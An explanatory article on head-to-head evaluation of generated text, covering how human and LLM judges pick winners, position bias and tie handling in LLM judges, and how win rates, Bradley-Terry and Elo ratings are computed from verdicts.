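# Head-to-Head Comparison of Generated Text: Scoring Systems and Counting Agreement Between LLM and Human Judges

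## What a head-to-head comparison records

In a head-to-head comparison, a person or a language model reads two texts written for the same prompt and picks the better one or calls a tie. Researchers use such comparisons to evaluate large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on tasks with no single right answer, such as writing a story or summarising an article. They then combine the results from many prompts to rank the models.

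Suppose the prompt asks for a notice telling tenants that the water will be off on Tuesday from 9 to 12. One answer reads, "No water Tuesday, 9 to 12. Fill a jug the night before." The other reads, "Dear neighbours, we are sorry to say that the water will be off on Tuesday morning. Thank you for your patience!" Each answer comes from a *system*, which is a model, or a model together with its prompt and settings, so one model run with two sets of instructions counts as two systems. The two answers together are a *pair*. The *judge* is whoever decides between them, and a language model in that role is an LLM judge. The *verdict* is the judge's decision that the first text is better, the second is better, or the two tie. A *tie* is any verdict without a winner, whether the judge chose it or an analyst assigned it afterwards by some rule.

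Which notice is better depends on what the judge is looking for. The curt one gives the hours, so a judge would probably choose it for completeness but the other for politeness. A *dimension* is a named quality, such as completeness or politeness, on which the judge compares the two texts separately. Coherence, relevance and originality are common dimensions.

Head-to-head comparison is much older than chatbots. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* described how to measure things by comparing them two at a time. He meant the law to cover qualities such as the excellence of specimens on an educational scale, as well as physical intensities. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the statistical model that chatbot leaderboards still use to turn wins and losses into ratings. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*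 (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) recounts how machine translation went back and forth between scoring and comparing. The field's main evaluation campaign used five-point scales in 2006, had people rank five translations against each other from 2007, moved to scores from 0 to 100 in 2016, and added the marking of individual errors in 2021. The turning point for chatbots was 2023, when *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues) presented MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models. Arena had about 30,000 votes after its first month and more than three million by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

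### Why compare instead of rating

An alternative is to show the judge one text at a time and ask for a number, which was long the more common practice. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites a count in which 82 of 147 studies used rating scales. It also repeats a 2010 complaint by Belz and Kow that people find such scales unintuitive and agree poorly when they use them.

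Numerical scores need a shared standard, which judges do not have. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, give this as their reason for collecting votes. They saw no way to hold so many visitors to the same grading rubric, whereas anybody can say which of two answers they prefer.

Standards also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides the best evidence, from 1,260,967 Arena votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. Arena visitors can vote that both answers are bad, which judges quality against the visitor's own standard. For the same pair of models, the share of such votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and averaged 17.1%. Among the votes that did pick a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, when visitors cast 92% of the votes.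 (It first fell by as much as 9.4 points in 2023, but on few votes and a small set of early models.) The same voters, tracked by network address, also grew harsher, so a changing crowd cannot be the whole explanation. A rating from 2023 therefore means something different from one from 2024, while preferences seem to have kept their meaning somewhat better.

LLM judges have a version of the same problem. Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to shift more than relative verdicts when one judge model is replaced with another. In *Aligning with Human Judgement*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) rescaled LLM scores for coherence to correct for the model's tendency to favour certain numbers. The average error against human scores fell from 1.62 to 1.16 on a set of stories but rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on a set of summaries. They concluded that the model and the people disagreed about what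 deserves a given score, which rescaling cannot fix.

### What a verdict leaves out

A verdict records which text the judge preferred, but not by how much. A judge who finds one text slightly better gives the same verdict as a judge who finds it far better.

Many verdicts together recover some of this, since a system that wins 90% of its comparisons is presumably further ahead than one that wins 55%. But equal win rates don't always mean equal gaps in quality. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, a companion paper to the 1927 law, gives a worked example with three specimens of increasing quality. Judges prefer the second to the first 71% of the time and the third to the second 71% of the time, yet the second gap in quality is one and a half times the first. The percentages are equal because judges' impressions of the better specimens vary more, which makes the larger gap harder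 to detect.

An LLM judge may pick a winner even when it scores the two answers almost equally. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two OpenAI models scored each answer in a pair separately on a ten-point scale. The average gap between the two scores was 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, and neither model's scores differed significantly between the two sets of answers. The same models still picked winners when asked to compare the answers directly, but on many questions with almost no difference in score, the winner changed when the comparison was repeated.

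Comparison also costs more as systems are added. Each of *k* systems can meet *k* − 1 others, and counting this way includes every pair twice, so one prompt yields

*k*(*k* − 1)/2

possible pairs. Four systems give 6 pairs, six give 15 and twenty give 190, where rating would need only 4, 6 and 20 judgements. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) uses 650 questions with six answers each, which makes 9,750 pairs for a single pass. It puts the cost of repeating its consistency checks with human experts at about $82,000 and 100 days. Judging each pair in both orders doubles the count again: Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *LLM Comparative Assessment*, worked with 16 summaries per article, or 240 comparisons for each article and dimension.

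If A beats B and B beats C, one can assume that A beats C and skip that comparison, as in a sorting algorithm. The number of comparisons then grows roughly as *k* log *k*. Liu and colleagues built their method on this idea, but had to allow for LLM judges that prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### Comparison tested against rating

Song and colleagues ran the most careful test with human judges. Professional translators judged news translations from Chinese to English and from English to German. The translations came from five pairs of systems for each language direction, and an automatic metric had scored the systems in each pair as close in quality. The same three translators judged each translation under three procedures: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and choosing the better of two translations without marking errors. The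 error marks convert into a score, so the one-at-a-time procedure is a form of rating.

Translators marked errors far more consistently when they saw two translations side by side. When two Chinese-to-English translations shared an error, translators marked the same words in both 67.5% of the time if they saw the texts together, but only 26.8% of the time if they saw them separately. Agreement between translators also improved, though less. On Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, one-at-a-time marking reached 0.22 for Chinese to English and 0.23 for English to German, while side-by-side marking reached 0.25 and 0.36. Simply choosing between the two translations, as most head-to-head comparisons ask judges to do, reached 0.24 for both language pairs, barely better than one-at-a-time marking. Its main advantage was that it cost about a third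 less. The translators did the one-at-a-time marking in 2023 and the rest in 2024, so some of these small differences may have nothing to do with the procedure.

Head-to-head comparison can also cost more than direct rating, because it can take longer. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues gave eight texts from four LLMs to twenty people, five for each of four methods. Comparing every text with every other required judging 28 pairs on each of ten qualities. This took about 61 minutes, while direct rating took 26. Three of the five people who made the comparisons called the task tedious or exhausting, and some began skimming. GPT-4 came first under every method, but the order of the other models varied. With five people per method, that variation could easily be due to chance.

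Results for LLM judges conflict. Liusie and colleagues had fairly small open models from 2023 score summaries from 1 to 10 or compare them two at a time, then checked the resulting rankings against human ratings. The best model at scoring reached rank correlations of only 0.10 to 0.20, while most models with at least three billion parameters reached 0.30 to 0.50 when comparing. Larger models had less to gain from comparing, and Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people nearly as well when it scored answers singly as when it compared them.

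Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found that LLM judges are more easily swayed by style when they compare answers than when they score them separately. They recorded which of two MT-Bench answers a judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style without changing its content. Across four open models, about 35% of the preferences flipped when the judge compared answers, and about 9% when it scored them separately. In a further test, with answers that broke one or more formatting instructions, judges that scored the answers still identified the better one after the worse one was given an assertive tone, while judges that compared them often did not. This suggests that the lower flip rate for scoring is not just the result of a 1 to 7 scale being too coarse to register a change of style.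 But a program can check whether an answer follows formatting instructions, so it is unclear how far the finding applies to qualities that a program can't check, such as originality, for which people most want a judge.

The number of ties depends on the procedure as well as on the texts, and the two lines of evidence also disagree about which procedure produces more. Song and colleagues' translators produced more ties when choosing between translations (16% to 19% of pairs) than when marking errors in one translation at a time (about 7%). When Tripathi and colleagues gave their LLM judges answers that followed the instructions equally well, the judges called a tie in 2% to 7% of comparisons but gave identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases. Part of the difference is arithmetic, since two scores on a seven-point scale often match, while two totals of weighted errors seldom do.

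### Choices made before the first verdict

A researcher first has to decide which systems to compare with each other. Comparing every system with one fixed baseline takes only *k* − 1 pairs per prompt for *k* systems, but the other systems are never compared directly. For MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues had LLM judges compare all pairs among six models. Arena uses a design between these two, choosing the pairs itself and favouring models of similar strength, where more votes are useful.

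Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, and its operators filter out conversations that mention a model or its maker, because knowing the brand may sway a visitor's vote. Researchers also randomise the order of the two texts or have the same pair judged twice with the order reversed (a *position swap*), because judges can favour a text for its position.

The available answers matter at least as much. A forced choice rules out ties. The standard MT-Bench prompt offers the LLM judge a tie on equal terms with the two wins, but the human judges, who read similar instructions, were also told to use the tie button sparingly. A prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) comes close to a forced choice, allowing a tie only for responses that are "truly indistinguishable". Song and colleagues gave their translators five options, from much better on one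 side, through about the same, to much better on the other. When adding up the results, they subtracted two points from a system for a much worse translation and one point for a worse one. This scale records a little of how far apart the two texts are, but it requires judges to share an idea of what "much" means.

Arena's "both are bad" button is different again. Chen and colleagues describe it with a threshold *r*, the quality an answer must reach before the voter accepts it. If *q*<sub>a</sub> and *q*<sub>b</sub> are the qualities the voter perceives in the two answers, the voter rejects both when

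max(*q*<sub>a</sub>, *q*<sub>b</sub>) < *r*.

In a "both are bad" vote, one response may still be clearly less bad than the other, and the vote does not show which. Analysts who want only three verdicts must decide how to count these votes. Zheng and colleagues counted them as ties when they trained a small LLM judge on Arena votes. In the later log that Chen and colleagues used, 18.7% of votes were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad", so counting them as ties there would nearly double the number of ties.

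Finally, a researcher can ask one overall question or one question per dimension. The MT-Bench prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, but the judge gives a single verdict. Zheng and colleagues list combining these qualities as a limitation of their study. Liusie and colleagues changed only the name of the quality in their question, which gives a separate verdict on each quality.

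### Forty pairs

The calculations below use an invented example, small enough to check by hand. Systems X and Y answer the same 40 prompts, which gives 40 pairs of texts. For each pair, one person and one LLM judge each decide which text is more coherent or call a tie. The table counts the pairs by verdict, with the person's verdicts in the rows and the LLM judge's in the columns.

| Person's verdict | LLM judge: X better | LLM judge: Y better | LLM judge: tie | Pairs in row |
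|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| X better | 12 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Y better | 3 | 8 | 1 | 12 |
| Tie | 6 | 5 | 1 | 12 |

The 6 in the bottom row, for instance, stands for six pairs on which the person called a tie and the LLM judge preferred the text from X.

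## How an LLM judge arrives at a win, a loss or a tie

The LLM judge in the forty-pair table recorded four ties. Each could mean that the model found the two texts equally good, that its choice changed when the texts swapped places, or that it gave both texts the same score. The table does not show which, so interpreting a tie requires knowing the steps between the prompt and the recorded verdict.

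### From prompt to raw answer

An LLM judge receives its instructions, the question and both texts in one prompt. Zheng and colleagues' prompt for MT-Bench first asks the model to act as an impartial judge and compare two answers to a user's question. It also asks the model to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. The question and the two answers follow, labeled "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". The model writes a short explanation and ends with a letter in double square brackets, which a program extracts. A or B marks the better answer, and C marks a tie.

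The letter refers to a text's position, not to a system, so the program has to keep track of the order. If the text from system X came second, B is a win for X. The program also has to handle answers without a usable letter, which GPT-3.5 gave on 2.5% of pairs in one of the 2023 tests. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, set such answers aside for a person to inspect. If the program counts them as ties instead, the total includes ties that the judge didn't declare.

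### One pair, two orders

LLM judges can show *position bias*, the tendency to favour a text because of its place in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B, an open model, to a question about business etiquette in Japan. GPT-4 judged the pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Both times it chose the answer that came first and called it more detailed, although the prompt had told it to avoid position bias. In one order it praised the advice on dress code and language, and in the other the advice on forms of address and eye contact.

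With only the first reading, GPT-3.5 would have won, and with only the second, Vicuna. The usual remedy is to count a win only if it survives the position swap and to record a tie otherwise. GPT-4 chose GPT-3.5's answer once and Vicuna's once, so the recorded verdict is a tie. With three possible answers in each order, the rule has nine cases:

| | Y's text first: X better | Y's text first: Y better | Y's text first: tie |
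|---|---|---|---|
| **X's text first: X better** | X wins | tie | tie |
| **X's text first: Y better** | tie | Y wins | tie |
| **X's text first: tie** | tie | tie | tie |

Seven of the nine cases end in a tie, but the judge called a tie both times in only one of them. The rule is especially strict when the judge prefers X in one order and calls a tie in the other, because it discards the preference for X. When Zhao and colleagues ranked systems, they scored the two orders separately, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie, so a win and a tie gave X three quarters of the available points. The strict rule is still in use, and *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) applies it to every comparison, with GPT-5.1 as the judge.

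Judging each pair once, in a random order, takes half as many judgments as the swap rule. Zheng and colleagues call this the more aggressive approach and think it can work at a large scale. Suppose a judge never declares a tie. On 100 pairs, it prefers X in both orders on 50, prefers Y in both orders on 20, and chooses by position on the remaining 30. The swap rule records 50 wins for X, 20 losses and 30 ties, or 65 points for X if a tie counts as half a win. With a single random order, the 30 unstable pairs go to X or Y by chance. X still gets 65 points on average, but a single run gives it between 62 and 68 points only about 80% of the time.

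Random order therefore needs half as many judgements but adds some noise to the total. It is much worse for studying single pairs, because the 30 verdicts decided by chance look just like the other 70. Their agreement or disagreement with a person's verdicts has nothing to do with the texts. A bias towards the first text still shows in the total, since that text wins well over half the time, but nobody can tell which pairs the bias decided.

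### How often the verdict changes

The best-known figures on position bias come from a deliberately hard 2023 test. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions of MT-Bench twice, which gave pairs of answers so similar that even people could not always tell them apart. GPT-4 gave the same verdict after the two answers swapped places on 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer on 75.0% of pairs, but part of this was a bias toward the name "Assistant A". After the researchers renamed the assistants, its consistency rose to 56.2%.

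Adding three sample judgements to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%. The longer prompt cost four times as much, and the researchers did not adopt it because a more consistent judge is not necessarily more accurate.

Figures for newer models are better, at least on ordinary pairs. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 LLM judges in March and April 2026, and had 16 of them judge pairs repeatedly in both orders. The median judge's verdict changed with the order on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of pairs from JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively right. The 9% is not directly comparable with GPT-4's 35% from 2023, because these MT-Bench pairs come from different models, some of them far apart in quality. The researchers also switched off built-in reasoning in seven models, which could have affected the figures.

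Recent models still often change their verdicts on pairs that are nearly alike. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had eight leading models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare versions of the same chatbot answer that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. The most consistent judge gave an inconsistent verdict on about 24% of comparisons, and the average was about 31%. These figures include changes from a tie to a win or the reverse. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, three smaller models were inconsistent on 25.3%, 44.4% and 76.2% of 1,120 pairs.

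*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) measured how the closeness of two texts affects whether a judge chooses the same one in both orders. Six small models compared school texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they were to understand. On the quarter of pairs that the teachers ranked closest together, GPT-5.4-mini chose the same text in both orders 66% of the time. On the quarter furthest apart, it did so 96% of the time. For Gemma-3-4B, the weakest of the six, the figures were 9% and 46%. Most ties that a swap produces therefore fall on pairs that are close, so "tie" is a reasonable label for them. A tie on a pair that people rank far apart is more likely to be a mistake, and Gemma-3-4B produced such ties on more than half of the pairs in the furthest quarter.

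Position bias in LLM judges can now favor either text, although older accounts say that judges prefer the first. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 showed an effect of position on 908 pairs of summaries from SummEval, a standard test collection. It chose the second text in both orders on 794 of these pairs and the first text in both orders on only one. The direction can also reverse between tasks for the same model. When GPT-5.4-mini was inconsistent, it chose the first text in both orders 97% of the time on the school texts but 3% of the time on student essays. A correction for position bias developed on one task could therefore worsen the bias on another, while the swap rule works in either direction.

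Two measures of position bias are easy to confuse. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes after a swap. Norman and colleagues also report how far the first text's share of wins lies from one half:

position bias = |*P*(first text wins) − 0.5|.

A judge that never calls a tie and flips on 20% of pairs has a bias of 0.10 if it always flips towards the first text. If half of its flips are towards the first text and half towards the second, the bias is zero, but the swap rule turns just as many pairs into ties. Across the 21 judges, the bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. A low bias is good for a randomised design, but it doesn't predict the number of ties.

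Repeating a comparison in the same order does not reveal position bias, because a judge that always picked the first text would give the same verdict every time. Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias in the study, yet its verdicts were almost perfectly repeatable, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1.

### Ties from scores

Researchers can also have the model score each text separately and give the win to the text with the higher score. Position bias cannot arise because the model never sees the two texts together, but equal scores become ties.

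When an LLM judge scores each answer separately, the number of ties depends mostly on how many different scores it uses. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, from March 2026, GPT-5 could give any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 of them. It gave both answers the same score in 59.8% of 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers. When it compared the same pairs directly, it called a tie on 3.9%.

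On 3,662 pairs, the scores tied although the dataset's reference ratings preferred one answer. Most of these ties happened because the scores were coarse, not because the answers were equally good. When asked to compare the answers directly, GPT-5 picked a winner 97.9% of the time, and 78.5% of its picks agreed with the reference. Its accuracy was 66.3% where the reference ratings were close and 94.1% where they were far apart.

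The 3.9%, like the 59.8%, depends on the method used, since the prompt for direct comparison nearly ruled out ties and the study mentions no position swap. A milder instruction or a swap rule would presumably have produced more ties. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges choose the better of two coding answers on several dimensions and then combined the choices. Only about 0% to 3% of cases ended in ties.

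Even with scores, the number of ties varies by judge. Five models in the March 2026 study scored answers to the same 500 prompts, and the share of tied pairs ranged from 24.8% for GPT-5.2 to 60.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. Averaging repeated scores breaks many ties, because two answers that both score 85 the first time may average 85.4 and 84.6 over several rounds. When GPT-5 scored each answer five times, the share of prompts on which two or more of the four answers shared the top score fell from 99% to 29%. But the share on which it picked the best answer rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so many of the new winners were little better than guesses.

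### Ties the judge calls itself

When a judge compares two texts directly and answers "tie" in both orders, it seems to have found them equally good. Models reliably answer this way when the texts are identical. Zheng and colleagues observed this in 2023. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues compared identical answers and got a tie in all 1,200 comparisons by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and all 400 by DeepSeek V4-Flash. These results are weak evidence of how models judge texts that are merely similar, as the advertisement pairs show.

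The wording of the instructions also affects how often a judge calls a tie. LLM judges tend to favour answers that display source titles, citation markers or quoted snippets, even when these add nothing. Zhao and colleagues built a set of tests, TraceJudgeBench, to find out what else a judge ignores when it is told to ignore such display. Each pair contains one plain answer and one with citation display. Most pairs answer questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one document. The pairs are divided into groups, and the meaning of a tie depends on the group.

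In each of 200 HotpotQA pairs, the two answers have the same content, so the correct verdict is a tie. Under a simple instruction to pick the better answer, GPT-5.5 chose the one with citations in 85.8% of comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 47.2%. Under the strictest instruction, all three correctly called a tie every time.

In another 100 borderline pairs, both answers are right and use the same main evidence, but the plain one is slightly more specific. Two human annotators both preferred the plain answer on only 1 pair, and at least one of them called a tie on 96. With the simple instruction, GPT-5.5 chose the vaguer answer with citations in 50.5% of comparisons. When told to ignore citation display, length and polish, the three judges called ties in 93% to 99.5% of comparisons, reflecting an uncertainty that the human annotators shared.

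In the last 100 pairs, both answers are again right, but the one with citations leaves out a necessary step. For example, one question asks where the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled. Both answers say Coahuila, Mexico, and describe a people called the Mascogos, but only the answer without citations explains how the Mascogos are connected with the Black Seminoles. Both annotators preferred the complete answer on 91 of the 100 pairs, so a judge that calls those pairs ties misses a difference that people can see.

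The researchers tried five instructions on these pairs, in order of strictness. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that ended in a tie.

| Instruction to the judge | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Choose the better answer overall | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Do not prefer an answer merely for looking cited | 0.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Ignore citation display, length and polish | 1.0 | 9.0 | 17.0 |
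| Put correctness first, then completeness of support | 1.0 | 28.5 | 21.0 |
| Call a tie if both final answers are equally correct | 98.0 | 89.0 | 85.0 |

The last row is the most striking but the least informative, since its instruction practically requires a tie. The row above it is more troubling. Its instruction was to choose the more complete of two equally correct answers, and these answers do differ in completeness, but Claude and DeepSeek still called a tie in more than a fifth of comparisons. They almost never chose the worse answer, so an evaluator who checked only whether the judge had stopped rewarding citations would have missed the problem.

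The effect is uneven, though. GPT-5.5 lost almost nothing before the final instruction. On 50 further pairs about financial reports, Claude still chose the complete answer 94% of the time after the fourth instruction, but DeepSeek's rate fell to 46%. The flawed answers were also made from templates, and judges may respond differently to more natural gaps in quality. Still, it seems safe to say that an instruction that removes a false preference can also remove a real one, and that how much it removes depends on the judge and the material.

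Zhao and colleagues recovered most of the lost verdicts by splitting each judgement into two calls. In the first, the model reduced each answer to a fixed record of its conclusions, supporting facts, reasoning and missing support, leaving out the citation display. In the second, it compared the two records. The three judges then preferred the complete answer in 97% to 100% of comparisons, at more than five times the cost of an ordinary judgement. Some of the improvement may come from the record itself, because identifying missing support is already part of judging an answer.

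### Making a tie rate readable

Published totals often combine ties that the judge declared with ties recorded because its verdict changed when the order of the two answers was swapped. Zheng and colleagues paired human votes with GPT-4's verdicts on the opening questions of MT-Bench. In 859 of the 1,343 pairs, both the person and GPT-4 chose a winner. In the other 484 (36%), the person called a tie, GPT-4 called a tie, or GPT-4's verdict changed after the swap. The researchers counted a changed verdict as a tie, so the totals do not show how many of the 484 were of each kind.

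The tie rate also depends on whether ties are counted per comparison or per pair. Under the fourth instruction in the table above, Claude called a tie in 28.5% of single comparisons, but Zhao and colleagues also report ties on 42% of pairs, probably because each pair appears in two orders and a tie in either one counted as a tie for the pair. The annotators called a tie on only 9% of these pairs.

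To make a tie rate interpretable, researchers need to report the exact wording of the tie option and any instruction about what to ignore. They also need to say whether the judge saw each pair once or twice and, if twice, how they combined the two answers, including a win in one order with a tie in the other. Publishing the counts for the nine cases of the swap rule helps most, because readers can then apply a different rule. If the verdicts come from scores, researchers need to report the scale, the number of different scores the model actually used and the smallest gap that counted as a win. They should also count the model's unreadable answers separately.

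Suppose the LLM judge saw each of the forty pairs once, in random order, and declared the four ties itself, for a tie rate of 10%. If its other 36 verdicts flipped at the 9% rate that Norman and colleagues found for the median judge on MT-Bench, judging each pair again with the positions swapped would turn about three of them into ties and raise the tie rate to about 18%. At the 17% rate they found on JudgeBench, it would turn about six into ties and raise the tie rate to about 25%.

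## Turning verdicts into system scores

### Win rates

The simplest score for a system is its *win rate*, the share of its comparisons that it wins. The one complication is ties. For a system with *W* wins, *L* losses and *T* ties, an analyst can count each tie as half a win,

(*W* + *T*/2)/(*W* + *L* + *T*),

or drop the ties,

*W*/(*W* + *L*).

Of the forty pairs, the person preferred system X on 16 and Y on 12, and called 12 ties. X scores (16 + 6)/40 = 55% if ties count as half wins and 16/28 = 57.1% if ties are dropped. The LLM judge preferred X on 21 pairs and Y on 15, and called 4 ties, so by the same two methods X scores (21 + 2)/40 = 57.5% and 21/36 = 58.3%. Dividing wins by all pairs would give X only 40% on the person's verdicts, even though X beat Y, so a published win rate is hard to interpret without its formula.

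Counting ties as half wins pulls the result towards 50%. If *t* is the share of ties and *w* is the win rate with ties dropped, then

win rate with ties as half − 1/2 = (1 − *t*)(*w* − 1/2).

The person tied 30% of the pairs, so counting ties as half wins instead of dropping them shrinks X's lead over an even score from 7.1 points to 5. The LLM judge tied 10%, so its lead for X shrinks less, from 8.3 points to 7.5. The two judges' results are 2.5 points apart with ties as half wins and 1.2 with ties dropped, so about half of the difference comes from how readily each judge calls a tie.

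The choice of formula never changes which of two systems is ahead when they are compared directly, but it can change the ranking when several systems are compared with a shared baseline. Suppose M and N each meet the same baseline 100 times. M wins 30, loses 10 and ties 60, while N wins 65 and loses 35. N leads by 65% to 60% if ties count as half wins, but M leads by 75% to 65% if ties are dropped. N both beats the baseline and loses to it more often than M does, and neither formula shows which difference matters more.

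A win rate also depends on the prompts and the judge. Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo compare GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B, an open model, on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 96.7% on Python game programming but only 53.3% on movie recommendations. They also asked two experts to judge battles that Arena visitors had already voted on. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo was 76.3% based on the visitors' votes, and 82.5% and 89.4% based on the two experts' votes.

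### The Bradley-Terry model

Win rates become unfair when systems face different opponents, since a mediocre system can score well against weak ones. The Bradley-Terry model corrects for this by estimating all the systems' strengths together. It gives each system *i* a positive strength *p*<sub>i</sub> and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = *p*<sub>i</sub>/(*p*<sub>i</sub> + *p*<sub>j</sub>).

A system with strength 3 beats a system with strength 2 in three comparisons out of five, at odds of 3 to 2. Most software works with the logarithm of the strength, *s*<sub>i</sub> = log *p*<sub>i</sub>. Substituting it and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by *p*<sub>i</sub> gives the logistic form:

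P(*i* beats *j*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−(*s*<sub>i</sub> − *s*<sub>j</sub>)</sup>).

Only the difference between two log-strengths matters, so adding the same number to every log-strength changes nothing. Analysts fix the scale by setting one system's log-strength to zero, as Chiang and colleagues do.

The model's strongest assumption is that odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 2, and B beats C at 3 to 2, then A must beat C at 9 to 4, or 69.2% of the time. Because each system gets only one number, the model cannot represent a particular weakness of A against C, or a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

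To estimate the strengths, an analyst looks for the values that make the observed verdicts most probable. Let *w*<sub>ij</sub> be the number of times *i* beat *j*, and *n*<sub>ij</sub> the number of times they met. Leaving ties aside for now, the likelihood is the product of the probabilities of all the verdicts:

*L* = ∏ P(*i* beats *j*)<sup>*w*<sub>ij</sub></sup>,

taken over every ordered pair of systems. Its logarithm is

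log *L* = Σ *w*<sub>ij</sub> [*s*<sub>i</sub> − log(e<sup>*s*<sub>i</sub></sup> + e<sup>*s*<sub>j</sub></sup>)].

Differentiating with respect to *s*<sub>i</sub> and setting the result to zero gives one condition for each system:

Σ<sub>j</sub> *w*<sub>ij</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> *n*<sub>ij</sub> P(*i* beats *j*).

The left side is the number of comparisons that system *i* won, and the right side is its expected number of wins under the model. If a system has won more often than expected, raising its rating improves the fit. The process stops when the two sides match.

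Suppose three systems meet 20 times per pair, with no ties. A beats B 12–8, B beats C 12–8, and A beats C 14–6. A then has 26 wins, B has 20 and C has 14. B won exactly half of its comparisons, and A is as far above half as C is below, so the solution is symmetric: if B's log-strength is 0, A's is some number *d* and C's is −*d*. The condition for A is

20/(1 + e<sup>−*d*</sup>) + 20/(1 + e<sup>−2*d*</sup>) = 26,

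and *d* ≈ 0.417 solves it.

| System | Wins out of 40 | Strength *p* | Log-strength *s* | Rating on the Elo scale, with B at 1000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 26 | 1.52 | 0.417 | 1072 |
| B | 20 | 1.00 | 0 | 1000 |
| C | 14 | 0.66 | −0.417 | 928 |

The fitted model predicts that A wins 12.06 of its 20 comparisons with B and 13.94 of its 20 with C, and A actually won 12 and 14. These verdicts fit the model unusually well because A's odds against C, 14 to 6, are almost exactly the product of A's odds against B and B's odds against C.

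With more systems no such shortcut exists, and a program has to search for the solution. A common method starts every strength at 1 and repeatedly replaces it with

*p*<sub>i</sub> = (wins of *i*)/Σ<sub>j</sub> [*n*<sub>ij</sub>/(*p*<sub>i</sub> + *p*<sub>j</sub>)].

In the example, the first round gives strengths of 1.3, 1.0 and 0.7, and the second gives 1.39, 0.98 and 0.64. The ratio of A's strength to B's rises from 1.30 to 1.42 and settles at 1.52 in later rounds. Chen and colleagues used an algorithm from this family to rate 129 models from almost 1.8 million Arena votes.

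When every system meets every other equally often, Bradley-Terry ratings put the systems in the same order as their win totals. The two orders can differ when systems face different opponents. Suppose a newcomer, D, meets only C and beats it 12–8. D's win rate is 60%, compared with B's 50%, but its fitted rating is 998, two points below B's, because B also faced A.

The method fails if a system wins or loses every comparison. Had C lost all 40, the likelihood would keep increasing as its rating fell, so no finite rating would be best. The method also cannot place two groups of systems on one scale if no system in one group is ever compared with a system in the other. Both problems are more likely in a small study than on a large website. Much of the recent theory deals instead with large numbers of items and comparisons. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (Fang, Han and colleagues,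 2026) focuses on the case where both numbers grow without limit.

### Elo: the scale and the update rule

The name "Elo" refers to two things, a scale for ratings and a procedure for calculating them, and a leaderboard can use the scale without the procedure. Both come from Arpad Elo's rating system for chess. On the scale, a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>).

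Elo uses the Bradley-Terry formula in different units. Multiplying a gap in log-strength by 400/ln 10, or about 173.7, converts it to Elo points, so a gap of 0.417 becomes 72 points. A 72-point lead corresponds to a predicted win rate of 60%, a 200-point lead to 76%, and a 400-point lead to 91%.

The zero point is arbitrary. GPT-4's June 2023 version had 1153 points on the December 2023 leaderboard that Chiang and colleagues published, but Chen and colleagues set it at 1000 as the reference for their analysis. On their scale, the average model in Arena's battles had 823 points in May 2023 and 1067 in August 2024. They calculate that a model drawn from the later battles would score about 78% against one drawn from the earlier ones.

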